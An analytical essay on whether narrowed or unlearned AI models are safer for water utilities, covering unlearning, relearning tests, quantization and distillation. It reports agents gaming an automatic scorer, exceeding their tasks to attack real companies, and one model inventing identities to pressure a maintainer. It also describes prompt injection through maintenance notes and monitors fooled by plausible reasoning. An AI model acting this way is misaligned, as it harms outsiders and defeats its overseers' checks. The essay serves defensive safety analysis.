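Unneeded capabilities have the least effect on mistakes. If a forecaster underestimates tomorrow's demand, the tank runs low whether or not the model can also write poetry. Some mistakes do depend on unneeded capabilities. The chatbot that might read "COI" as a certificate of insurance could do so only because it knows about insurance, and a language model can describe a convincing shutdown procedure for the wrong make of pump. A model that can only output a water level between zero and five meters can make far fewer kinds of mistakes, but much of that protection comes from the restricted output, and engineers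 could restrict a general model's output in the same way.

Unneeded capabilities matter more when an outsider steers the model. An attacker might plant instructions in a maintenance note that an AI assistant reads. If the assistant is a general model, the attacker can try to make it write a program, summarize the network's layout or compose a false but believable message to the operator. A narrow model that turns twelve sensor readings into one of eight fault codes doesn't follow written instructions. The attacker can still falsify the readings to get a wrong code, so narrowing the model reduces what an intruder can gain but doesn't keep the intruder out.

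The danger that a plant's model could help write malicious code is easy to overstate, because an attacker can download a general model to do that. But the plant's model has access to plant data, and the operators trust it. It may also sit on a network that the attacker can reach only by planting a note for the model to read, with no way to send further instructions. In that case, a model that can adapt a plan to what it finds is much more useful to the attacker than one that can't. The hazard therefore comes much more from general abilities combined with access than from knowledge that anyone could look up.

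The ten risks in the December 2025 guidance do not include a model taking a harmful route without being instructed to. Two events in July 2026 provided evidence that this can happen.

### Two events in July 2026

The first took place at OpenAI, which was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week.

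About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Some joined even though they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. In a shorter account of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that an unreleased OpenAI model did most of this and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The exact counts deserve some caution because the investigators had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

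The second event happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

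In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone either. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

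The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so UK AISI then examined how far it had misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulator. They restarted it just before the model submitted the code, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

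Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

### What the events say about unneeded capabilities

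Both tests called for hacking, so the models needed their skill at attacking computers. The events are therefore a poor example of what people usually fear, which is a model with a harmless job and a dangerous extra skill. The capabilities the models didn't need were more ordinary. Retrieving data from a simulated network does not require inventing identities or pressuring a stranger, and solving an ExploitGym exercise does not require organizing hundreds of other agents. These general abilities gave the models extra ways to reach the goal, which is what one would expect if the premise is right.

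Nobody ran the same tests for comparison on a model that could attack computers but couldn't write a persuasive message. Such a model might have stopped or found a different target.

General ability is also not enough by itself to produce such conduct. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, was the exception among the seven, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no attacks by it to analyze. They think part of the improvement may come from the model noticing that someone might be testing its behavior. A utility can't count on a model behaving as well when it believes it is unobserved, so this result is not enough to conclude that better training makes narrowing unnecessary.

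How much of this applies to infrastructure depends on what the model is connected to. For example, an alarm assistant built on a general model might have no tools or network access, and only read an alarm and return a paragraph of text.

| Conduct in July 2026 | What it required | Could the alarm assistant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking outside computers | Tools and a network | No |
| Contacting strangers under invented names | Internet access | No |
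| Coordinating with other agents | A shared place to leave messages | Only if other models read its answers |
| Trying one route after another | Many steps with feedback from each | Hardly, within a single answer |
| Justifying a convenient conclusion with bad reasons | Text output | Yes |

The last of these could matter in a control room. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although human developers who use such assistants keep the same file. An adviser tasked with keeping the pumps running might similarly find a reason to treat a high pressure reading as a sensor fault. This is speculation, since the evidence comes from long hacking tasks, not questions about alarms. A model that outputs only a demand forecast cannot make such an argument. It can still learn to exploit a badly chosen score, for instance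 by saving energy while letting the tank's reserve run low, but engineers can see that in the water level.

### Would limiting permissions achieve the same?

If the alarm assistant is safe because it has no tools or network access, critics can fairly ask why the model should also be narrow. UK AISI's response to its own incident supports that objection. It tightened control over internet access, began to add live monitoring, and wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A waterworks should meet at least that standard.

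Advocates of narrow models can reply that people granted the permissions in both July events for sensible reasons. OpenAI's agents could install software packages from an internal store, and the minimal permissions needed for that also let them leave messages for one another. Wijk and colleagues understand that the store's designers had not built it to isolate its users from one another. UK AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to target people. How narrow a permission is depends on everything a model can do with it, including things nobody expected. At the pumping station, an assistant might have permission to write in the maintenance log, which another model reads the next morning. A general model could leave instructions for that model in the log, while a classifier with eight fault codes could enter only one of those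 codes.

The traditional order of safety measures also seems to favor narrowing. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a US military standard that calls for eliminating hazards where possible and reducing their risk only when they can't be eliminated. On this view, removing a capability eliminates the hazard, while restricting permissions only reduces the risk. But removing a network cable also eliminates a hazard, and engineers can see that the cable is gone. They can also list permissions and test each one. A leftover capability is harder to find, as SmolLM2's inconsistent test scores showed.

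For this reason, permissions should come first, with narrowing as a second layer. Suppose engineers overlook a dangerous permission in one installation in 50, and narrowing leaves the matching capability in place in one model in 10. If the two failures are independent, both occur in one installation in 500. They probably aren't fully independent, since a hurried team is likely to do both jobs badly, but using both layers should still be better than using only one.

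How much protection the second layer adds depends on the job. For a model with a one-way feed of data and a single number as output, permissions already provide nearly all of it. Narrowing helps most with an agent that has to read from many systems and write to several, because its permissions must be broad. But such an agent's job is usually so open-ended that nobody can list the capabilities it needs. Neither measure prevents the misuse of permissions that the job requires. Even a very narrow controller that is allowed to open a relief valve could open it at the wrong moment, which is why the station has a separate trip device.

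### Is the dangerous knowledge also useful?

The other main objection is that a seemingly unneeded capability may later be needed. A model that knows how intruders attack a water system might recognize that the falling tank level, the steady pumps and a login from an unfamiliar computer are signs of the same attack, while a model without that knowledge might report a faulty sensor. In the UK AISI incident, people who could recognize an attack helped to stop one. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

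Recognizing an attack often takes less knowledge than carrying one out. A narrow detector trained on normal network traffic can flag a strange login without being able to write malicious code. But it can't determine whether the login came from an intruder or a contractor with a new laptop, and making that distinction may take some of the knowledge that narrowing would remove. The objection to narrowing is therefore strongest for models that investigate alarms, and weak for models that set pump speeds.

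A model that has the knowledge also may not use it. Mythos 5 could say, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the share of attacks in which a model explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57% across models. A utility that keeps a general model for its knowledge of attacks is betting that the model will use that knowledge in the middle of a long task without being asked.

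A utility can often avoid the choice by separating knowledge of attacks from control of the equipment. One model, trained as fully as possible on attacks, can monitor the network without being able to send commands, while the controller is trained only to run the pumps. The monitoring model will need checks of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident at the company, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on sensor readings and commands, and ignores the other model's explanations, would be harder to mislead in this way.

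## Whether unlearning removes a capability or hides it

A controller trained only on pump data has not learned how to attack a network. Many narrow models start out as general ones, however, and engineers have to remove capabilities from them. The argument for narrow models depends on those capabilities staying removed. Unlearning is a good way to test whether they do, because engineers choose in advance what the model should lose and can then try to restore it.

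### Never learned, removed and suppressed capabilities

A model can fail an exam on a subject for three reasons. It may never have learned the subject. It may have learned the subject but had the capability removed, so that teaching it again takes about as much training as teaching a model that never had it. Or the capability may only be suppressed, so that it no longer shows in the model's answers but comes back after a little retraining. The score is equally bad in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

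A relearning test measures how much training it takes to bring the capability back. Engineers fine-tune the unlearned model on the missing subject and record its score during training. They give the same training to a reference model that never saw the subject. Suppose the reference model needs 1,000 training steps to reach a score of 60%. If the unlearned model reaches that score in 50 steps, the capability was suppressed, and if it needs 950, the capability was almost entirely removed. Many real results fall in between.

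Comparison with a reference model trained without the missing facts matters because fine-tuning can raise any model's score. In *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which tested models that store facts as links between entities, even the reference model recovered some of the missing facts during later fine-tuning. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that an unlearned model had kept anything.

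In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods whose result closely matches a model retrained without the data. They point out that a very low exam score can be a bad sign, because a model that never read a document can often answer some questions about it from general knowledge, while a model that refuses all such questions scores zero. They also note that rewording a question, or asking it in another language, is often enough to bring back an answer the model had supposedly forgotten.

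Relearning tests can also make a method look better than it is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some recovered little of the missing subject, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged their general behavior. Relearning scores alone would rank such a model near the top, even though a utility would notice that it was useless.

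### Three unlearning methods

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three common methods. (This is a different team from the one that turned SmolLM2 into a rod controller.)

Gradient difference combines the two aims of unlearning in a single number, which training then minimizes:

loss = −(error on unwanted examples) + (error on wanted examples)

Maximum entropy keeps the second term and changes the first. The new first term pushes the model toward giving every possible token equal probability on unwanted examples, so that the output carries no information.

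Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. It pushes the activations for unwanted examples toward a random direction and keeps those for wanted examples close to their original values.

These methods can quickly make a skill disappear from a model's answers. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a small model learned arithmetic in 1,000 training steps. Maximum entropy then cut its accuracy in multiplication and division from 87% to about 1% in ten steps, while its accuracy in addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Ten steps probably did not erase everything the model had learned about multiplication and division in the first 1,000.

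### Identical outputs, different capabilities

These methods may be too crude. Unlearning would ideally produce a model whose outputs match those of a model that never saw the unwanted data. Engineers normally have no such model to copy, but Lee and colleagues built one to test whether even copying its outputs perfectly would remove a capability.

In the main version of the experiment, the unwanted capability was Korean. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text, using the KL divergence to measure the mismatch. The divergence fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now predicted the next token in a Korean sentence almost exactly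 as a model that had never read Korean would. As a control, the researchers trained a randomly initialized model to copy the oracle in the same way.

The researchers then tested how quickly all three models relearned Korean over 500 training steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean text. They repeated the test with ten learning rates, which set how much each step changes the model, and used the fastest relearning at each point because a test with a badly chosen rate can miss a hidden skill.

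The formerly bilingual model picked up Korean quickly. The oracle was much slower, and the control learned at close to the oracle's pace. The same thing happened in a second version with 300-million-parameter models, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division and the oracle had been trained only on addition and subtraction.

The control rules out the idea that copying the oracle somehow makes a model quick to learn. Both students copied the same teacher on the same text and ended up with nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting parameters, so the fast relearning must come from something left over in the bilingual model. (The control's slowness is also why Lee and colleagues recommend distilling a model after unlearning.)

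Two models can behave identically even if one has a hidden capability and the other never learned it. For example, a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, might output *a* × *b* × *x*, where *b* detects a signal in the input *x* and *a* passes it on. In one copy, training set *b* to 1 and unlearning then set *a* to 0. In another copy, which never learned the task, *a* is 0 and *b* has a random value of 0.01. Both copies output zero for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

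Suppose an engineer trains both copies to output *x*. The first adjustment to *a* is proportional to *b*, so it is 100 times larger in the copy that once had the skill. At one typical step size, that copy gets halfway to the right output in 6 steps, while the other takes about 55, even though neither produced any of that output before training.

A skill can go undetected in a language model far more easily than in this example, because the model has millions or billions of parameters and an exam covers only a small fraction of its possible inputs.

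### Durability tests in 2026

Unlearning methods have improved since that experiment, but not enough to change the general conclusion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to the middle of that year. It distinguishes suppressed behavior, weakened internal traces and true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. According to the survey, suppression is enough for some purposes, such as stopping a model from reciting copyrighted text, but not for hazardous knowledge.

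Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a behavior rather than knowledge. They used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. When instructed to please the user, both models often endorsed the user's wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly. In a control room, a model that behaved this way would agree with an operator who had misread an alarm.

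Their main method trained each model on its own honest answers, with a note in the reasoning that acknowledged the pressure and declined to give in to it. Before the training, an automatic check flagged deceptive answers on 71% of QwQ's test questions, and afterwards on 3%. Ten steps of retraining on examples of the old behavior brought the rate back to 59%. R1 went from 63% to 7%, and then to 79%, which was worse than where it had started. (An audit of flagged answers by a language model gave lower rates of deception than the automatic check, but confirmed that the habit had returned.)

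For comparison, the researchers gave the same ten examples to the original models and counted only questions that these models had answered honestly. The examples induced deception on 44% of those questions in QwQ and 31% in R1. They therefore restored deception in the unlearned models more easily than they induced it in the original ones, as would be expected if unlearning had suppressed the capability. Measurements inside models that had unlearned deception by a closely related method are consistent with this. Those models still represented the instruction to please the user, but a shift in their late layers canceled its effect.

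A short retraining test can give a misleading result. When Tang and Khanna merged the changes from the related method into QwQ's main parameters, deception stayed at 2% to 3% after ten retraining examples but reached 88% after twenty-five. In versions they had hardened against retraining, deception was also low after ten examples, at 4% for QwQ and 11% for R1, but in hardened QwQ it was back up to 86% after twenty-five. Hardened QwQ also followed harmless standing instructions only 71% of the time, compared with 94% before any unlearning, a serious loss for an adviser that has to obey a plant's operating rules.

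*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer comparison. The researchers applied unlearning to a Llama model with about a billion parameters, targeting a tenth of a collection of invented personal profiles, and then retrained it on the whole collection for up to ten passes. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete after being given the beginning. A score of 1 means the model can produce the whole answer without being given any of it.

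Besides RMU, they tested two other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat unwanted text as a rejected answer. Forget-retain pruning (FRP), their own method, sets about 3% of the parameters in certain layers to zero, choosing those that matter for the unwanted text but not for other text.

| | Never taught | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength before retraining | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
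| After 1 pass | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| After 5 passes | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| After 10 passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| General performance before retraining | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.568 | 0.405 |

RMU looked best before retraining, scoring even lower than the model that had never seen the profiles. Yet the RMU model recovered more in one pass than the never-taught model learned in ten, so RMU had plainly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. FRP came closest to removal. The FRP model needed between five and ten passes to reach the level that the never-taught model reached in ten, but FRP also reduced the model's general performance by about a third.

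The outcome also depended on how strongly the test retrained the model. In the same study, RMU's score after a single pass ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, depending only on the size of the training adjustments. A test that finds no recovery may therefore have retrained the model too weakly.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the fragility. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, called dominant components, and only a little along the many others, called minor components. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant ones. When the researchers retrained the model, they often found that more than 90% of that change had reversed. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is

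1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore left the dominant components out of the calculation, so that unlearning would act mainly on the minor ones. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a set of hazardous facts about computer security, retrained it on 80% of that set, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The retraining doesn't teach the tested facts, so if they come back, the model probably still had them after unlearning.

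With plain RMU, the score on the tested facts rose by 26.0 points after retraining, and the new technique only reduced this rebound to 25.1. The technique helped more when added to a method that was already more robust, cutting the rebound from 17.0 points to 5.7 on computer security and from 7.6 to 3.6 in a similar test on biology. The rebound figures overstate the gain on computer security, because about half of the improvement came from a higher score before retraining. The score after retraining still fell, from 37.2% to 31.6%, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

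Two papers from November 2026 report stronger results. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO answered 26% of exam questions correctly, about the same as guessing. After three passes of retraining, it answered 51% correctly, but with the paper's own method the score stayed at 26%. In *Spectral Unlearning*, a model that had unlearned with one version of NPO stayed close to a reference model that had never been taught the material, even when retrained on a tenth of the forgotten examples. By the definition used here, this is close to removal, though the test was fairly mild. Given Tang and Khanna's result with twenty-five examples, longer retraining would be worth testing.

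### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer can also try not to teach a model a capability in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology that could help someone build a weapon. A blocklist flagged every document with at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the final phase of training and restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

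The researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than models with other safeguards in almost every comparison. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the retraining used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so the result doesn't rule out that a determined, well-funded group could teach the models the subject.

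O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of biology questions, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Xiao and colleagues and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* used questions from the same family of exams, so part of any rise in the scores they report may reflect better guessing.

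An important gap in filtering is that models can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, because they could still read and reason about a subject they had never been trained on. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted text, prevented this, but it failed once the researchers had also retrained the model.

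Filtering training data also works much better for some capabilities than for others. A blocklist can find documents about viruses, and it could probably find documents about PLC malware. It is hard to imagine one that finds the documents that teach a model to persuade a stranger or to try one route after another, the abilities that mattered in the July 2026 events. Only the developer can filter a model's training data, so a utility that downloads the model has to trust the developer's claim to have done so or run its own relearning test.

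### How a capability could return in a plant

Deliberate retraining is probably a minor worry at a waterworks, because an intruder who can change the model's parameters is already deep inside the network and may have easier ways to cause damage. But a capability could also come back by accident during ordinary maintenance. Studies of this mostly used language models that were made to forget news articles, fictional people or exam subjects, so applying their findings to a model in a plant is an inference.

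**Retraining on site data.** A utility might fine-tune its alarm adviser on its own maintenance logs every few months. Researchers have often tested such harmless retraining, with mixed results. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on text that contains none of the forgotten content can bring it back, and traces the effect to sentences structured like the forgotten ones. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that loosely related text can do the same. The paper suggests that unlearning may leave the part of the model that carries the knowledge intact, and that training on a nearby topic acts on that part. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), even training on unrelated material could undo an erasure, mostly by moving the parameters straight back toward their earlier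 values.

Further training restores unlearned capabilities to widely varying degrees. Chen and colleagues used RMU to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hazardous computer security from 45% to 27%. One pass of training on material the model was supposed to keep raised the score to 42%. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RMU to forget the invented profiles regained very little from the same kind of training. In the deception study, Tang and Khanna found that 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers did not bring the habit back in the variants they tested. Filtered models did best. O'Brien and colleagues found that training them on general text left their scores on the missing subject unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

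A plant's logs may be riskier than the harmless text in these studies, although this is conjecture. Technicians record when they bypass a trip device to test it. A model that had unlearned how to defeat protection equipment would be given descriptions of bypassing it in every new batch of logs.

**Compression for small hardware.** When a pumping station's computer is too small for a model at full precision, engineers use quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values. Quantization can undo unlearning without any training. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) credits this discovery to Zhang and colleagues in 2024. In its own tests on news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision, but about 54% after compression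 to 4 bits.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains this with the spacing of the allowed values:

Δ = (largest parameter − smallest parameter) / 2ᴺ

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the parameters lie between −0.08 and 0.08. At 4 bits, the allowed values are 0.01 apart. If unlearning moved a parameter from 0.0312 to 0.0331, both numbers round to 0.03, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the spacing is about 0.0006, and the change survives. Unlearning methods are especially exposed to this because they try to change the parameters as little as possible, so as not to damage the model's other abilities.

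Follow-up work shows that engineers can avoid the problem in at least some cases. The method in *KUDA* (2026) still worked after compression to 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit compression somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness. For the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for knowledge the model was meant to forget rose from about 19 to 29 on news articles after 4-bit compression, but fell on books. Xiao and colleagues did not test compression. The sensible precaution is to run the relearning test on the compressed model that will be installed in the station.

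**Document retrieval.** Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by supplying an abstract with each question, which gives direct evidence that a model can use knowledge it lacks once a document provides it. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, and a relearning test would not detect the problem. If an alarm adviser can search the manual for the station's PLC, it can probably explain how to reprogram the PLC, even if its developer filtered out that knowledge.

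This also gives utilities a useful form of control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database on a sensitive subject. Similarly, a waterworks could give its network-monitoring model access to reports on past attacks, but keep those reports out of the collection that its alarm adviser uses. The limit would then be a permission, which someone could change by mistake.

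**Vendor updates.** An update could plausibly restore an unlearned capability, though this is conjecture. A vendor could replace the model with a newer version and forget to repeat the unlearning. It could add improvements developed on the original model, which might partly reverse the unlearning. Or it could compress the model more heavily to save memory. In each case, the model might still answer the operators' usual questions as before, so nobody at the station would have a reason to check for the capability. A purchase contract could require the vendor to rerun the relearning test on the exact version it ships and report the result alongside that of a reference model that was never taught the capability.

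## What distillation leaves behind and what it passes on

Lee, Foote and colleagues found that an unlearned model relearned Korean quickly because its parameters still held something from its earlier training. A new model trained only to copy the unlearned model's outputs never receives those parameters, so distillation might remove a capability that unlearning had only suppressed. But in other experiments, student models picked up skills and habits from a teacher model through unrelated data. A utility that buys a distilled control model needs to know whether to expect distillation to remove a capability or pass it on.

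### Unlearning first, then distilling

Lee and colleagues first train a model on all the data, wanted and unwanted. They then apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as maximum entropy, until the model shows little of the unwanted skill. Finally, they create a student model with random parameters and train it to match the unlearned model's outputs. The student sees all of the original training text, including the Korean, but the unlearned model's outputs on Korean text show little skill for it to learn.

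The researchers then gave the student the relearning test. It relearned both Korean and arithmetic more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, with all three unlearning methods. In some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

The two-parameter model that outputs *a* × *b* × *x* helps explain this. It relearned quickly because unlearning had left *b* at 1. A new student might start with *b* at 0.01, and copying a teacher that always outputs zero never raises *b*. The student would therefore learn the skill as slowly as the copy that never had it.

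The result depends on how well the first unlearning worked. When RMU left too much arithmetic in the teacher's outputs, the student relearned it quickly. In another small experiment, the team made a story-writing model unlearn stories about trees, and its distilled student was also easy to retrain.

### UNDO, a cheaper version

Training a student from random parameters costs far more than unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it, a method they call UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). After unlearning, they make a copy of the model and change all of its parameters:

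perturbed parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × noise

The suppressed parameters are those of the unlearned model, and the noise consists of random values like those a new network starts with. The number α sets how much of that model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0, the copy is identical to the unlearned model and just as easy to retrain. At α = 1, nothing of it is left, so the student starts from scratch.

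Suppose a parameter is 0.50, its noise value is −0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new value is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20), or 0.188. Shrinking the old value lowers it by 0.30, and the noise lowers it by only another 0.012. In the experiments, β also mattered much less than α.

The researchers then distill the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the material it is meant to retain, or has gone through the original training data once. Higher values of α made the resulting model more resistant to relearning but required more compute. For Korean, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, because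 only the unlearning step needs labeled examples.

That saves only a modest amount of compute, and the intermediate settings are not especially efficient either. One critic estimated from the results that getting halfway from plain unlearning to the robustness of filtered retraining takes about 30% of the compute needed for retraining.

UNDO did less well on a more realistic problem. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every parameter by 0.75. UNDO made both unlearning methods they tried more resistant to retraining, but it also lowered the model's score on general exam questions by 4.9% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they stopped distilling too early, since they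 used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. This is plausible, but the clearest successes still come from very small models, such as the 100-million-parameter model used in the Korean experiment.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that data filtering's advantage in robustness over RMU grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed 13 times less retraining text than one whose developers had removed medical words from its training data. Large models therefore seem to have the most to gain from distillation after unlearning, but it has been tested least on them.

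### Is this data filtering by another name?

Lee, the lead author, has since become more pessimistic about unlearning. On this view, a network does not store a capability in a separate piece that an engineer can cut out, so a method that leaves most of the parameters intact can only suppress it. Durable removal requires heavy damage followed by rebuilding, and even heavy damage does not guarantee it. If so, there may be no durable method that takes little compute. *Spectral Unlearning* is some evidence against this because it came close to removal without distillation, though its test was mild.

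Other researchers have objected that unlearning followed by distillation is much like data filtering. A model unlearned with RMU roughly produces noise when a text looks hazardous and otherwise answers normally. Training a student on these outputs resembles using a classifier to remove hazardous text and training on the rest. The team replied that its method needs far fewer labels, but the critics pointed out that engineers can also train a classifier on a small labeled sample and use it to sort the rest.

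The team's better reply is that a teacher that still knows the subject can pass that knowledge to the student through its probabilities, even when engineers distill only on filtered, harmless text. Hinton and colleagues showed that this can happen with a student that learned to recognize 3s without seeing one. The critics' comparison therefore holds for training a new model directly on filtered text, but not for distilling from an unmodified teacher, which is what a vendor does when it distills a general model only on pump data.

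### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student then tended to name the owl as its favorite animal.

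A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's parameters are those of the base model plus a small change *d*. For a given input, let *g* be the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g* · *d*, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A training step changes the student's parameters by a small multiple of (*g* · *d*) × *g*. How far this moves the student in the direction of *d* is proportional to

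(*g* · *d*)²

A square is never negative, so the step either moves the student toward the teacher or makes no progress in that direction, whatever the input was about. A student that starts from different parameters has a different gradient, so the square becomes a product of two different numbers, which may well be negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step, according to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

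In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more consequential than a harmless fondness for owls can spread in the same way, starting with a skill the student could not already have had. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher reached an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average answer.

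The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. The researchers removed any text containing digits or words from the task, then trained a second copy of the base model, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The student reached an R² of 0.38. The best linear formula for each output reaches 0.27, so the student had learned at least some of the network's nonlinear behavior. A student trained on the same text without the probabilities learned to answer with four numbers, but its R² was 0.00.

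Text sampled from a teacher model was enough to strengthen an ability the student already had. When a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered unrelated requests and a student trained on those answers, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%. It reached 60% when the researchers fine-tuned, in both models, only the layers that relate tokens to one another. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers did not improve.

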